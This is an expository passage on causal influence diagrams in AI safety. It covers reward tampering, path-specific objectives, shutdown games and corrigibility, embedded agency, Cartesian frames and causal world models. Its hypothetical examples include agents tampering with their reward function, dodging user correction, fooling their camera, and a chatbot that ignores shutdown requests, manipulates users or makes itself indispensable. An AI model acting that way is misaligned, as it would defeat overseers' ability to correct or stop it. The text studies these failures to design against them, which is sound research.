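The engineers want diamonds and no rocks, so the first number should be 1 and the second −1. By mistake, the agent starts with the signs reversed. If it crosses the square where the user stands, the user corrects both numbers. Two other squares hold the numbers, and the agent flips a number's sign by stepping on its square.

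In the diagram, the reward function is a chance node Θₜ that can change from one step to the next. The agent's first action *A₁* can raise the next reward *R₂* through the state of the grid (*A₁* → *S₂* → *R₂*), as the engineers intended, or through the reward function (*A₁* → Θ₂ → *R₂*). Because of the second path, the agent may have an instrumental control incentive on the reward function, and in this grid it does. The optimal policy is to set both numbers to 1 and then push everything into the goal area.

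Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested a remedy in 2007, for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. The agent still predicts the future states of the grid, but it scores them all with the reward function it has now. At time *k*, its objective changes from the first of these sums to the second:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

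Here *m* is the last time step. Everitt and colleagues call this **current-reward-function optimisation**. The agent cannot affect Θₖ, because that node comes before its action at time *k*. Later versions of the reward function no longer have an arrow into the rewards the agent is maximising, so it gains nothing by changing them to give higher rewards.

The agent will still choose its later actions by whatever reward function it has then. If it collects rocks and the user then corrects it, it will spend time taking the rocks out again. This is **time inconsistency**, and an agent that foresees it has a reason to avoid the correction. In the diagram, the path is now *A₁* → Θ₂ → *A₂* → *S₃* → *R₃*, which reaches the reward through the agent's own next action. Such an agent keeps away from the user and delivers rocks.

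Engineers can also cut this path by having the agent plan as if it would choose all its later actions using its current reward function. The agent then has no reason to protect or change that function. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong used the same idea in 2016 to design agents that people can safely interrupt.

Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and each agent delivers everything it has a reason to deliver. The rewards for the final state are:

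| Agent | What it does | Reward it receives | Reward the engineers intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Flips the diamond number, delivers everything | 3 | −1 |
| Current reward function, foresees later changes | Avoids the user, delivers the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current reward function, ignores later changes | Crosses the user's square, delivers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The last agent succeeds partly by luck, because its ordinary route happens to cross the user's square. It has no incentive to seek the correction, and it would have delivered the rocks if its route had led elsewhere. Which of the last two designs is better depends on whether the engineers worry more about accidental damage to the reward function or about being unable to change it.

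Another approach gives the agent a reason to seek corrections. The agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. In the grid, it goes to the user as soon as possible. But the incentive to learn can be harmful, for instance if the agent forcibly interrogates the user. The agent may also ignore a correction that it wrongly judges uninformative.

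An agent can also leave the reward function alone and falsify its input. In a second grid, it can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image. An agent that knows it has stuck a picture on the lens doesn't believe the picture is a diamond. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

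All these remedies depend on the diagram being correct. For the agent that ignores later changes, Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read its reward function, it might rewrite the function to convince them that it would cooperate. The diagram would then need an arrow from Θ₂ to *S₃*, and the incentive to tamper would return. Everitt and colleagues reply that drawing the diagram exposes such assumptions, so engineers can judge them case by case. In *Agent Incentives*, they reply that designers know the arrows they built, but this does not settle who might read the reward function after deployment.

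Even if the diagram is right, the engineers still have to specify a good reward function and train an agent that pursues it. An agent that learned some other goal could tamper to achieve that goal.

### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extend the idea to any variable that an agent should not use as a means. They call a variable *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by manipulation. A person's political beliefs are an example. Engineers perhaps should not decide which beliefs a system encourages, but they can try to ensure that it has no incentive to change them.

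Let *Z* be the protected variable, *a* the action the agent is considering, and *ā* a default action chosen by the designers. The agent maximises

$$E\big[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\big]$$

This is the utility the agent would get from *a* if *Z* took the value it would have had under the default. Subtracting the expected utility of the default gives the effect of *a* along every path that avoids *Z*, hence the name **path-specific objective**. The subtracted term is a constant, so it does not change which action is best. When there are several steps, the calculation also fills in the later actions with the policy the agent currently expects to follow.

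In the lecturer example, attendance is the protected variable and an offline lecture is the default. The objective holds attendance at 80 for both choices, so its value is 72 if she stays offline and 77 if she goes online. She therefore goes online, although fewer students then attend and the real average falls to 65.

The lecturer who put her lecture online reduced attendance without trying to. If her objective had penalised any change in attendance, she would have kept the lecture offline. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish their method from training an agent to avoid influencing a variable, and from training it to keep the variable constant. An agent trained to keep a variable constant would have a reason to counteract even changes that it did not cause. For example, an agent trained to keep a person's opinions constant might hide news that would change them.

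Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him in. A path-specific agent evaluates the short way as if the person were still there, so pushing him has no value to it and it goes the long way. If he falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short way, because his position is now part of the situation it faces. When they gave the path-specific agent a 10% chance of a random action at each step, it averaged 1.43 instead of 1, because it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way.

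The method makes the agent safe only if the protected variable is *stable*, meaning that harm is unlikely unless something aims at it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a hammer. They tested the method in a simulation where users become more interested in whatever topics they are shown. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even a recommender that chose topics at random changed users' preferences, so preferences in this simulation are not stable, and removing the incentive to change them cannot be enough.

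To compute the objective, the designers must know or assume several things:

- which variables to protect, which is partly a moral question;
- every route from the agent's actions to those variables, including indirect ones, since a route that they overlook restores the incentive;
- how the protected variables would develop under the default;
- what utility the agent's action would produce in combination with those values, even if the two never occur together.

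For the third item, Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy. If that is impossible, the designers can use a rule for how the variable tends to change by itself, or assume that it stays as it is now. Current-reward-function optimisation uses the last method, with the reward function as the protected variable. The estimate must not depend on anything downstream of the agent's action.

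The fourth item is harder. Two experiments were enough for the lecturer, but experiments are not always enough when there are several steps. Suppose a recommender's posts affect how long people stay on a site, and the time they spend there affects both their opinions and their later clicks. The objective uses the time they would have spent under the default to work out their opinions, and the time they actually spent to work out their clicks. No experiment can give the same person both amounts of time. A simulator can, by running both cases with the same noise. Outside simulation, the designers have to add assumptions or accept an approximation.

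Farquhar and colleagues accept that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into the variables of a causal graph. Designers know the arrows in a simulator because they built them, and this is largely true of a reward function running on an isolated computer. Farquhar and colleagues think stability is also a reasonable assumption for such a reward function. They suggest that political opinions may be stable too, since they already withstand pressure from many sides, but admit that this assumption would fail if the posts a user found most interesting were also the ones that would radicalise them.

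### Shutdown games

An off switch is useful only if the agent lets people use it. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues proposed that AI systems should be *corrigible*, which includes tolerating attempts to switch them off and not deceiving the people who might do so. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turn part of this idea into a family of diagrams, which Carey's thesis calls **shutdown games**. Each contains a directed path

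$$D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to U$$

which may also pass through other variables. The agent first makes a decision *D₁* that may influence the human's request *H*. It then makes a decision *D₂* about how to respond. *S* records whether the agent has shut down, including any other agents it has created, and *U* is the human's utility. Unlike in the earlier diagrams, the utility node belongs to the human, and the question is which agents will serve it. A value of 0 for *H* is a request to shut down, and a value of 0 for *S* means that shutdown has happened.

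Separating *D₂* from *S* lets the diagram represent an agent that tries to shut down but fails because it earlier created helpers it can't stop. The human's request is a chance node, so the human doesn't have to behave rationally.

Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot whose designers trained it to keep people talking. Suppose half of its users gain 1 from further conversation, the other half lose 2, and everyone gets 0 if it shuts down. If it leaves the users alone and does as they ask, it continues only for those who benefit, and the average utility is 0.5. There are three ways for this to go wrong, each with an average of −0.5:

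- The chatbot ignores requests to stop and opens a new window. It lacks **obedience**, which requires that it shut down with probability 1 if the human's request is set to "shut down".
- It charms unhappy users into staying. They lack **vigilance**, which requires that the human ask for shutdown whenever shutdown would leave them better off, given what they can observe.
- It makes itself indispensable, so that shutdown would cost every user 3. The unhappy users are now right not to ask, since losing 2 is better than losing 3. The chatbot lacks **caution**, which requires that shutting it down would not leave the human with negative expected utility.

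In symbols, the three conditions are

$$P(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1$$

$$E[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^H] < E[U_{S=0} \mid \mathrm{pa}^H] \;\Rightarrow\; H=0$$

$$E[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$$

where paᴴ is what the human observes. An agent is **shutdown instructable** if it meets the first and third conditions and ensures that the human meets the second.

Carey and Everitt prove that the human's expected utility is then at least 0. When shutdown would be better for the human, a vigilant human requests it and an obedient agent complies. In every other case, letting the agent continue is at least as good as shutting it down. The human therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution guarantees that shutting down is not harmful.

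They compare this with **shutdown alignment**, under which the agent shuts down whenever the human would be better off, whether or not the human asks. A shutdown-aligned agent that is also cautious cannot harm the human on average either, but it need not follow instructions. A chatbot could trick every user into asking for the opposite of what was good for them, then do the opposite of what they asked. In the example it would still score 0.5.

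Carey and Everitt describe this chatbot's flaw using Alexander Turner's idea of **non-obstruction**. An agent is non-obstructive if, after a change in the human's values and behaviour, the human would still do at least as well with the agent as with shutdown. If the users came to care only about being obeyed, the contrary chatbot would give them −1, while shutdown would give them 0. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. The condition does not require caution, so the indispensable chatbot is non-obstructive even though its users lose 0.5 on average.

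| Property of the agent | Human not harmed on average | Follows every request to shut down | Non-obstructive if the human stays vigilant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown instructable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shutdown aligned and cautious | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Obedient and ensures vigilance | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |

These guarantees do not rule out all manipulation. An instructable agent could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as they were better off overall. The definition concerns behaviour and its consequences, whereas Soares and colleagues also cared about what an agent attempts. Carey and Everitt prefer a definition based on behaviour because people can test behaviour without access to the agent's internals.

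### Training an agent to accept shutdown

None of the earlier training objectives that Carey and Everitt examine produces a fully instructable agent without strong assumptions. The oldest, *utility indifference*, gives the agent a bonus equal to the utility it loses by being shut down. If a chatbot expects a utility of 10 from continuing and 0 from stopping, it receives a bonus of 10 when someone stops it. It then gains nothing by preventing a shutdown request, but it plans as if no request will come, so it may create helpers that nobody can switch off.

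Jessica Taylor's *causal indifference* (2016) avoids this by cutting the path from *D₁* to *H* in the agent's objective. If *Rᴺ* is the reward for its normal task and *Rˢ* is a reward for shutting down, the agent maximises

$$E[R^N \mid do(H=1)] + E[R^S \mid do(H=0)]$$

Each term of the objective sets the human's request from outside, so the agent's influence on the request does not count, and the agent has to prepare for both cases. It avoids creating helpers that it can't stop, because they would reduce its reward in the second term. This is a path-specific objective with the request as the protected variable, and it has the same weakness. The agent has no incentive to mislead the human or to keep them informed, so its ordinary behaviour may leave them unaware that anything is wrong. Carey and Everitt must therefore assume that an indifferent agent preserves the human's vigilance.

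Completely removing the agent's influence on the shutdown request may also be a mistake. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops an earlier requirement that agents must not cause shutdown requests, since an agent that encourages people to shut it down when its actions would lead to catastrophe may be desirable. Causal indifference gives an agent no reason to do this.

Another approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, makes the human's utility the agent's objective and lets the agent learn about it from the human's behaviour. Such an agent may ignore a request to stop if its initial beliefs about the human are wrong. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), even getting an agent to optimise a human's utility is a difficult open problem.

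Carey and Everitt themselves propose maximising any reward subject to the three conditions. If some policy meets them, the result is instructable by definition. But vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility function, and designers who knew that function could have the agent maximise it. Carey and Everitt therefore treat the conditions as a target for methods that do not need the whole function, such as having AI advisers debate a plan or preferring actions whose effects are small and reversible. They expect some of these methods to fall short, because vigilance has to hold with probability 1. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a looser guarantee for a model in which a human and an agent each see only part of the situation. If the agent learns its objectives and plans with small enough errors, the probability that it breaks any of the safety conditions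 stays within a bound.

The guarantee for shutdown games also depends on the diagram, and here the designers determined fewer of the causal links. They know how the button connects to the program, but they know much less about what the overseer will notice, and they did not choose what harms the overseer. The node *S* is also a problem because it has to cover everything the agent has set in motion. Carey and Everitt point out that shutting down a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and that shutting down one that has delegated its work to other agents may achieve nothing.

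## The embedded-agency objection: the agent is part of the world it acts on

In an influence diagram, the analyst marks some variables as the agent's decisions and treats the rest as the world. This division is usually called the **Cartesian boundary**, after René Descartes, who thought that mind and matter were different substances. The analyst has to draw it even when the system has no obvious edge, as when it has delegated its work to other programs. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue that real agents have no such boundary, because they are physical parts of the world they act on. They think that existing theories of rational choice do not explain how such agents could choose well.

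### A player and a robot

Demski and Garrabrant compare two characters. The first, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into pictures. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he doesn't need to think about his own brain because nothing in the game can affect it.

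Emmy is a robot who is part of the world she wants to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same kind of parts. Her choice is also a fact about the world, and she will make only one, so it is unclear what it means for that choice to be better than the alternatives she doesn't choose.

Alexei's formal counterpart is AIXI, an ideal agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No program can compute AIXI, so AIXI does not occur in any of the environments it considers. Influence diagrams also place the agent outside its environment, because the chance and utility nodes form a function and the agent supplies the input.

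Demski and Garrabrant derive four problems from Emmy's situation.

**Decision theory.** Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. If it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, the probability that it takes the five is 0. The conditional probability of any result given that it takes the five is then 0/0, which is undefined.

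An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. Suppose it takes the ten unless it can prove that the five pays more, and consider the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If this sentence had a proof, the agent would find it, take the five and get 5. The half about the ten would also be true, because logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true. So if the sentence has a proof, it is true, and the agent can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, the sentence therefore has a proof. An agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the five.

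**World models.** Emmy cannot store an exact model of a world that contains her, since the model would have to contain a full copy of itself. Bayesian learning starts with a list of possible worlds, and many of its guarantees assume that the true one is on the list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how this assumption fails for AIXI. If the environment contains a second AIXI, no program can generate that environment, so the true world is missing from the first AIXI's list. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) builds the limitation into its definition of an agent as an automaton that the environment simulates, so the environment always has more capacity than the agent.

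Emmy can improve herself or build a more capable helper, and she has to trust this successor without being able to predict what it will do. People do this on a small scale when they plan a driving route and leave the details to their later selves.

Suppose one part of an agent tracks the facts and another part chooses actions, judging its own success by the first part's reports. If the second part becomes much more capable, it may gain by deceiving the first.

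### What a decision node assumes

We can apply the objection to influence diagrams by examining the five assumptions behind the decision node in the model that Everitt and colleagues use.

| Assumption | Where it enters the model |
|---|---|
| The options are given | The decision has a fixed, finite set of values |
| The policy is free | Any function from observations to options is allowed |
| Nothing in the graph computes the decision | The decision has no function until someone supplies a policy, and a new policy leaves all other functions unchanged |
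| Observations arrive intact | The policy receives the true value of each variable with an information link |
| The boundary does not move | The same variables stay decisions throughout |

Suppose Kim discovers that she can also hire a marquee, worth 85 in sun and 80 in rain. The marquee is the best choice after either forecast, and her expected value rises from 59.2 to 82. The forecast, which was worth 11.2, is now worth nothing, and the weather loses its response incentive. The arrows have not changed, so the graph still admits both incentives. Whether an incentive is actually present, and how large it is, therefore depends on the list of options. The tests on the arrows hold for any list, provided that new options affect only variables the old ones could affect.

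A new tool can break that condition. If the redesigned recommender learns to run code on the company's servers, it may be able to edit the click-prediction model before that model calculates the recommender's reward. The diagram then needs an arrow from the decision to the model, and with that arrow it admits an instrumental control incentive that the designers thought they had ruled out.

Suppose Kim's forecast arrives in a cipher that would take her years to break, and a friend gives her a decoded copy. The arrows run from the weather to the coded forecast to the decoded copy, and Kim sees both forecasts. The coded forecast blocks every path from the decoded copy to her payoff, so by the d-separation test the decoded copy is nonrequisite and Kim loses nothing without it. That is true of an ideal reasoner who can break any cipher at once, but without the decoded copy Kim's expected payoff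 would drop from 59.2 to 48.

So for an agent with limited computing power, the test for value of information is no longer sound. The tests for response incentives and value of control are also unsound, because both begin by deleting the links from nonrequisite observations. They rule out a response incentive on the decoded copy, although Kim responds to it, and any value in controlling its accuracy, although she would benefit from doing so. The test for an instrumental control incentive remains sound, because Everitt and colleagues' proof holds for any policy, optimal or not.

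The assumption that nothing in the graph computes the decision fails when the agent has a copy. Suppose two robots with the same program and the same experiences play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If an analyst draws the second robot's move as a chance node, the first robot's optimal policy is to defect, because defecting is better for it whatever the second does. But the same program determines both moves, so both robots defect and each gets 1. If one decision node stands for both robots, the optimal policy is to cooperate, and each gets 3.

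The diagram with the chance node admits no instrumental control incentive on the copy's move, because no path leads to it from the decision. Yet the only reason to cooperate is that the copy will cooperate too. All four incentives depend on the assumption that every other function stays fixed when the agent's policy changes, because their definitions refer to optimal policies or the best attainable utility, and both are calculated that way. Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already acted on an accurate prediction of the agent's choice, raises the same difficulty.

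People can also respond to an agent's rule without responding to any single act. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals once at random, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may treat it as an anomaly. If stealing is part of its normal behaviour, the interviewer will not hire it. An experiment that sets the agent's action from outside shows only the effect of the random theft.

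An agent that relies on memory can lose the direct information link between an observation and a later decision. Suppose a household robot reads the forecast in the morning, stores it in a log that it can edit, and in the evening chooses Kim's location from the log alone. The diagram then has no direct link from the forecast to the location. The forecast and the robot's morning decision have arrows into the log, and the log has an arrow into the location. This is the same structure as in the example of Kim's fridge magnet, so the diagram is not soluble and van Merwijk and colleagues' test for value of information does not apply.

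The single-decision test also assumes that the agent's observations are intact. If Mr Jones has read the weather forecast, a neighbour's report of the same forecast adds nothing, because the forecast blocks the path. But if something may have garbled his memory of the forecast, the neighbour's report becomes useful.

A recommender might write a program on Monday that chooses Tuesday's posts. An analyst may draw that program as a chance node, which puts it on a path from Monday's decision to Tuesday's clicks, and the graph then admits an instrumental control incentive on it. The analyst may instead draw Tuesday's choice as a second decision by the same agent, in which case the program is no longer something for the agent to control. Demski and Garrabrant think an embedded agent has no basis for preferring either drawing, because its future self is just another part of its environment. Path-specific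 objectives also depend on which drawing the analyst uses, since designers must know which events count as the agent's actions.

### Cartesian frames

One response is to keep the boundary but let the analyst move it. In slides titled *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) starts from a set *W* of possible worlds and defines a **Cartesian frame** over it as

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

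*A* is the set of the agent's options, *E* is the set of the environment's options, and *a* · *e* is the world that results from *a* and *e* together. A small frame can be written as a table, with a row for each option of the agent and a column for each option of the environment. Here the agent decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
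| **No umbrella** | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

The table determines what the agent can do. The agent can *ensure* a set of worlds if some row contains only worlds in the set, and *prevent* it if some row contains none of them. It *controls* the set if it can do both. In this frame the agent controls whether it carries an umbrella.

The agent can *observe* a set of worlds if it can make its behaviour depend on whether the actual world is in the set. For any two rows, there must be a row that gives the same results as one of them inside the set and the same results as the other outside it. The agent in this frame cannot observe the weather, because it has no row for "umbrella if it rains". A second frame on the same four worlds adds the missing rows:

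| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| **No umbrella** | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| **Umbrella only if it rains** | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| **Umbrella only if it is sunny** | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

This agent can observe the weather, and it also controls whether its umbrella matches the weather. In an influence diagram, the analyst would draw an information link from the weather to the decision. In a frame, the agent's ability to observe the weather follows from the rows.

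*Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant's longer account, describes two more extreme frames over these worlds. If the agent is a powerless bystander, the frame has one row and four columns. The agent controls nothing but counts as observing everything, because an agent with one option trivially satisfies the definition of observing. If the agent and the weather form a single agent, the frame has four rows and one column, and the agent controls everything and observes nothing.

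Garrabrant proves that in Cartesian frames, as long as the environment has at least one option, no agent can both control and observe the same thing. If an agent could both control and observe whether it carries an umbrella, it would have an option that amounted to "carry an umbrella if and only if I am not carrying one". Influence diagrams rule this out by assumption, since they forbid loops.

Frames can also represent an agent that might not exist. If we add a third column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, every entry in that column is the same world. The agent no longer controls whether it carries an umbrella, because it cannot rule out the meteor, but it can still ensure that it carries one if there is no meteor. A decision node has no such case, because it always takes one of its values.

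*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines operations that turn one frame into another. *Committing* removes some of the agent's rows, *externalising* moves part of its choice into the environment, and *internalising* moves part of the environment into the agent.

In the two-robot example, the team's frame has four rows, one for each pair of moves, and a single column. Externalising the second robot's move gives a two-by-two frame for the first robot. Committing the team to the rows where both robots make the same move leaves two rows. If we add the payoffs, defecting is best in the two-by-two frame and cooperating is best in the team's two-row frame. The theory describes both boundaries exactly, but it does not determine which one the robot should use.

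Frames cannot yet replace influence diagrams in incentive analysis. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities and a full treatment of utility to later work, and "optimal policy" cannot be defined without both. They also assume that an agent can choose freely among its options, so frames do not solve the problem of the agent with the two banknotes.

Garrabrant also wants to derive the variables from the possible worlds, instead of starting, as Pearl does, with a list of variables that someone has already chosen. He pursued this in a later theory, finite factored sets. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), a podcast interview, introduces the theory with a chess player whose move depends on her guess about her opponent's reply, when that reply depends on her move.

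### How far the defence goes

Every model leaves things out. Kim is a physical part of her town, but her diagram is still a good guide to where to hold the party. Garrabrant agrees that modeling the agent as separate from the world is often useful, but wants to treat this separation as an approximation with known limits.

It is hard to know when the approximation holds. The statistician Leonard Savage distinguished the "small world" of a decision problem, whose options and outcomes the agent knows, from the larger world that it simplifies. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that there is no general guarantee that the best act in the small world is also best in the larger one, and in Kim's case it was not, as Kim learned on finding out about the marquee.

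An analyst who foresees a problem can often add it to the diagram. The robot's log and an agent's tools can be chance nodes, and Everitt and colleagues added the reward function when they studied tampering. But moving a part out of the agent leaves a smaller decision node with the same five assumptions. The analyst also has to think of each part first, and an agent that extends itself may acquire parts that are not in the diagram.

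A better defence is to read the policy as the designer's choice. The designer is outside the problem, as Alexei is outside his game. With the banknotes, she compares a program that takes the five with one that takes the ten, and chooses the one that takes the ten. With the two robots, she compares a program that makes both defect with one that makes both cooperate, and chooses cooperation. Demski and Garrabrant accept that the answers are easy to see from outside. They reply that anyone who can swap one agent for another has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and that making this division is most of the problem.

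This reading also has a drawback. When a single program makes several decisions, the choice of program needs its own node, and no observation comes before it. If the university's choice of a grade-predicting program were the decision node, no path would lead to it from an applicant's race. The test would then show no response incentive on race, although the chosen program would still treat applicants differently because of it. The analyst could no longer use the test to answer the question it was designed for.

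The designer's choice of program also doesn't settle how the program will act in situations it wasn't chosen for. Suppose engineers train a robot on prisoner's dilemmas against unrelated opponents, where defecting earns the most, and then deploy it alongside a copy of itself. The training diagram shows that the robot will learn to defect against those opponents, but not whether it will recognise the copy or treat the copy's move as something it can influence. Both depend on the robot's own model of the world, which is smaller than the world and may not include the truth among its possibilities. Demski and Garrabrant warn that in such cases an agent may fail to identify the causal structure of its environment.

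## The learned-model view: a robust agent must already contain the causal model

Demski and Garrabrant's warning raises the question of when an agent will get the causal structure of its environment right. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent, whatever its architecture and training, has learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it performs well under a large enough set of changes to that environment. An observer can reconstruct that model from the agent's choices.

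Richens and Everitt measure performance by **regret**, which is how far a policy's expected utility falls short of the best attainable. If Kim uses the living room, with an expected utility of 46, when the best option is the porch, with 48, her regret is 2. They model **distributional shifts**, differences between the environment an agent trained in and the one it faces later, as interventions.

### What the theorems assume

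Richens and Everitt start from a causal influence diagram with one decision and one utility node. They also assume the following:

- **The observer knows the utility function.** She doesn't know the probabilities or the arrows between the chance nodes.
- **The decision does not affect the environment.** No chance node lies on a path from the decision to the utility. Kim's party satisfies this, and so do most prediction tasks, since labelling a photograph doesn't change what is in it.
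- **The best choice depends on the environment.** If the garden were best in any weather, Kim's choices would reveal nothing about the weather.
- **The problem is not finely tuned.** The theorems hold for "almost all" problems, which means that anyone who drew the probabilities and utilities at random from a smooth distribution would have no chance of hitting an exception. One exception is a variable that changes how widely a payoff varies but not its average. It never affects the best choice, so choices carry no information about it.
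- **The agent has a policy for every shift in a large set.** The set contains every *local intervention* on the chance nodes and every mixture of them.

A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables. Examples are making it rain, swapping sun and rain, and moving every object in an image three pixels to the left. A mixture of local interventions applies one of them at random, with stated probabilities. Richens and Everitt restrict the theorems to local interventions and their mixtures because defining a more general change might require knowing the causal graph. For instance, a rule that made the weather depend on the forecast would create a loop if the forecast depended on the weather.

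The agent knows which shift has taken place but cannot retrain. Its task would be harder if it had to detect the shift itself, so it would still need any knowledge it needs here. The observer can also hide some of the agent's observations, which counts as another shift.

### The three theorems

The first theorem shows that an observer who knows an optimal agent's policy for every shift in the set can work out the graph and all the probabilities for every variable upstream of the utility. These include variables the agent never sees, and variables such as Kim's forecast that affect the utility only through the decision.

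The second result allows the agent to make mistakes. If the agent's regret is at most δ under every shift, the observer can recover an approximate model, and the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. The recovered graph contains no false arrows but may lack some whose effects are too weak to detect.

The third is the converse. Someone who has the causal model can find the best policy for any shift, and for any other utility that depends on the same variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, regret grows in proportion to the error. Together, these results mean that learning to cope with all these shifts and learning the causal model are the same problem.

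*Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, is often cited for a similar conclusion. Richens and Everitt point out that its theorem shows only that some optimal regulator acts as a deterministic function of the system's state. A regulator that does the same thing in every state would meet this condition, though nobody could learn anything about the system from it.

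### Reading Kim's model from her choices

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose an observer wants to know how much better option A is than option B under some intervention, and call this unknown advantage *x*. She also picks a second intervention that fixes every variable the utility depends on. She knows the utility function, so she can calculate A's advantage under this second intervention. Suppose it is −1, so the agent prefers B.

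She then mixes the two, giving the first intervention weight *q* and the second weight 1 − *q*. The advantage of A under the mixture is

$$q\,x + (1-q)(-1)$$

She raises *q* from 0 until the agent switches from B to A. At that point the agent is indifferent, so the expression equals zero. If the switch comes at *q* = 0.7, then *x* = 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The observer has learned the size of the advantage by seeing only the agent's choices.

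Suppose the observer in Kim's problem knows the payoffs but not the chance of sun. The observer hides the forecast from Kim and tells her that the weather will take its natural course with probability *q*, and that otherwise the wizard will make it rain. In rain the porch is worth 20 and the living room 50, so the porch's advantage is −30. Kim chooses the living room for low *q* and switches to the porch at *q* = 0.9375, where the two have equal expected payoffs. The porch's advantage in natural weather must therefore be 30 × 0.0625/0.9375 = 2. If the chance of sun is *s*, this advantage is 80*s* − 30. Setting it equal to 2 gives *s* = 0.4, the true value.

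The observer can also learn how reliable the forecaster is by letting Kim read the forecast and using a different mixture. With probability *q* the wizard makes the sun shine and leaves the forecaster alone. Otherwise he makes it rain and sets the forecast to "sunny". Let *a* be the probability that the forecaster says "sunny" on a sunny day. When Kim reads "sunny", the odds of sun are *aq* to 1 − *q*. Kim is indifferent between the living room and the porch when the chance of sun is 0.375, or odds of 3 to 5. She switches at *q* = 3/7, so *a* must be 0.8. A similar mixture shows that the forecaster says "sunny" on a rainy day with probability 0.2.

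Since 0.8 and 0.2 differ, changing the weather changes the forecast, so there is a causal path from the weather to the forecast. To check the other direction, the observer hides the forecast again, forces it to "sunny" and repeats the first experiment. Kim still switches at 0.9375, so the forecast has no effect on the weather. If she had believed that forecasts control the weather, she would have put the chance of sun after a forced "sunny" forecast at 0.727 and switched at about 0.52.

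For larger problems, Richens and Everitt work backwards from the utility. They first recover the probabilities of the variables that directly affect it, then the probabilities of those variables' causes, and so on. At each step they hold the other variables fixed, so only one unknown probability remains.

### Regret and the simulation

An imperfect agent may not switch at exactly the optimal point. If Kim tolerates a regret of up to 1, she may switch anywhere between *q* = 0.906 and *q* = 0.969, and an observer who treats her switch point as exact will estimate the chance of sun at between 0.387 and 0.414. If she tolerates only 0.5, the range shrinks to between 0.393 and 0.407. Halving the tolerated regret roughly halves the error, as the second theorem predicts.

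Richens and Everitt tested the algorithm on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had one yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, *X* and *Y*, with the causal direction between them chosen at random. The simulated agent took the better option, unless the worse one was within the regret bound, in which case it picked at random. The algorithm's only input was these choices. When the bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two options before any shift, the algorithm still found the right causal direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with half for guessing. The errors seemed to grow less than proportionally with regret.

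This is good evidence that the recovery procedure tolerates mistakes. But the simulation computed each agent's choices from the true model and then added errors, so it provides no evidence that trained agents acquire causal models.

### What follows for training and for incentive analysis

The theorems also limit what training can achieve. Suppose a system learns to diagnose a disease from symptoms, using a large set of patient records. The disease causes the symptoms, but the records alone are usually also compatible with the symptoms causing the disease, just as Kim could not tell from the weather records whether the barometer controlled the pressure. If the trained system coped with every shift, an observer could recover the direction of causation from its choices. The records don't determine that direction, so no training method can produce such a system from them without further assumptions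 or data from the changed environments.

The proofs require only a collection of policies, one per shift. If a company retrains its system from scratch after every change, the collection still reveals the causal model, but the information came from the new environments, and no single system need have had it beforehand. The conclusion that an agent has already learned the model therefore holds only if the agent adapts without retraining.

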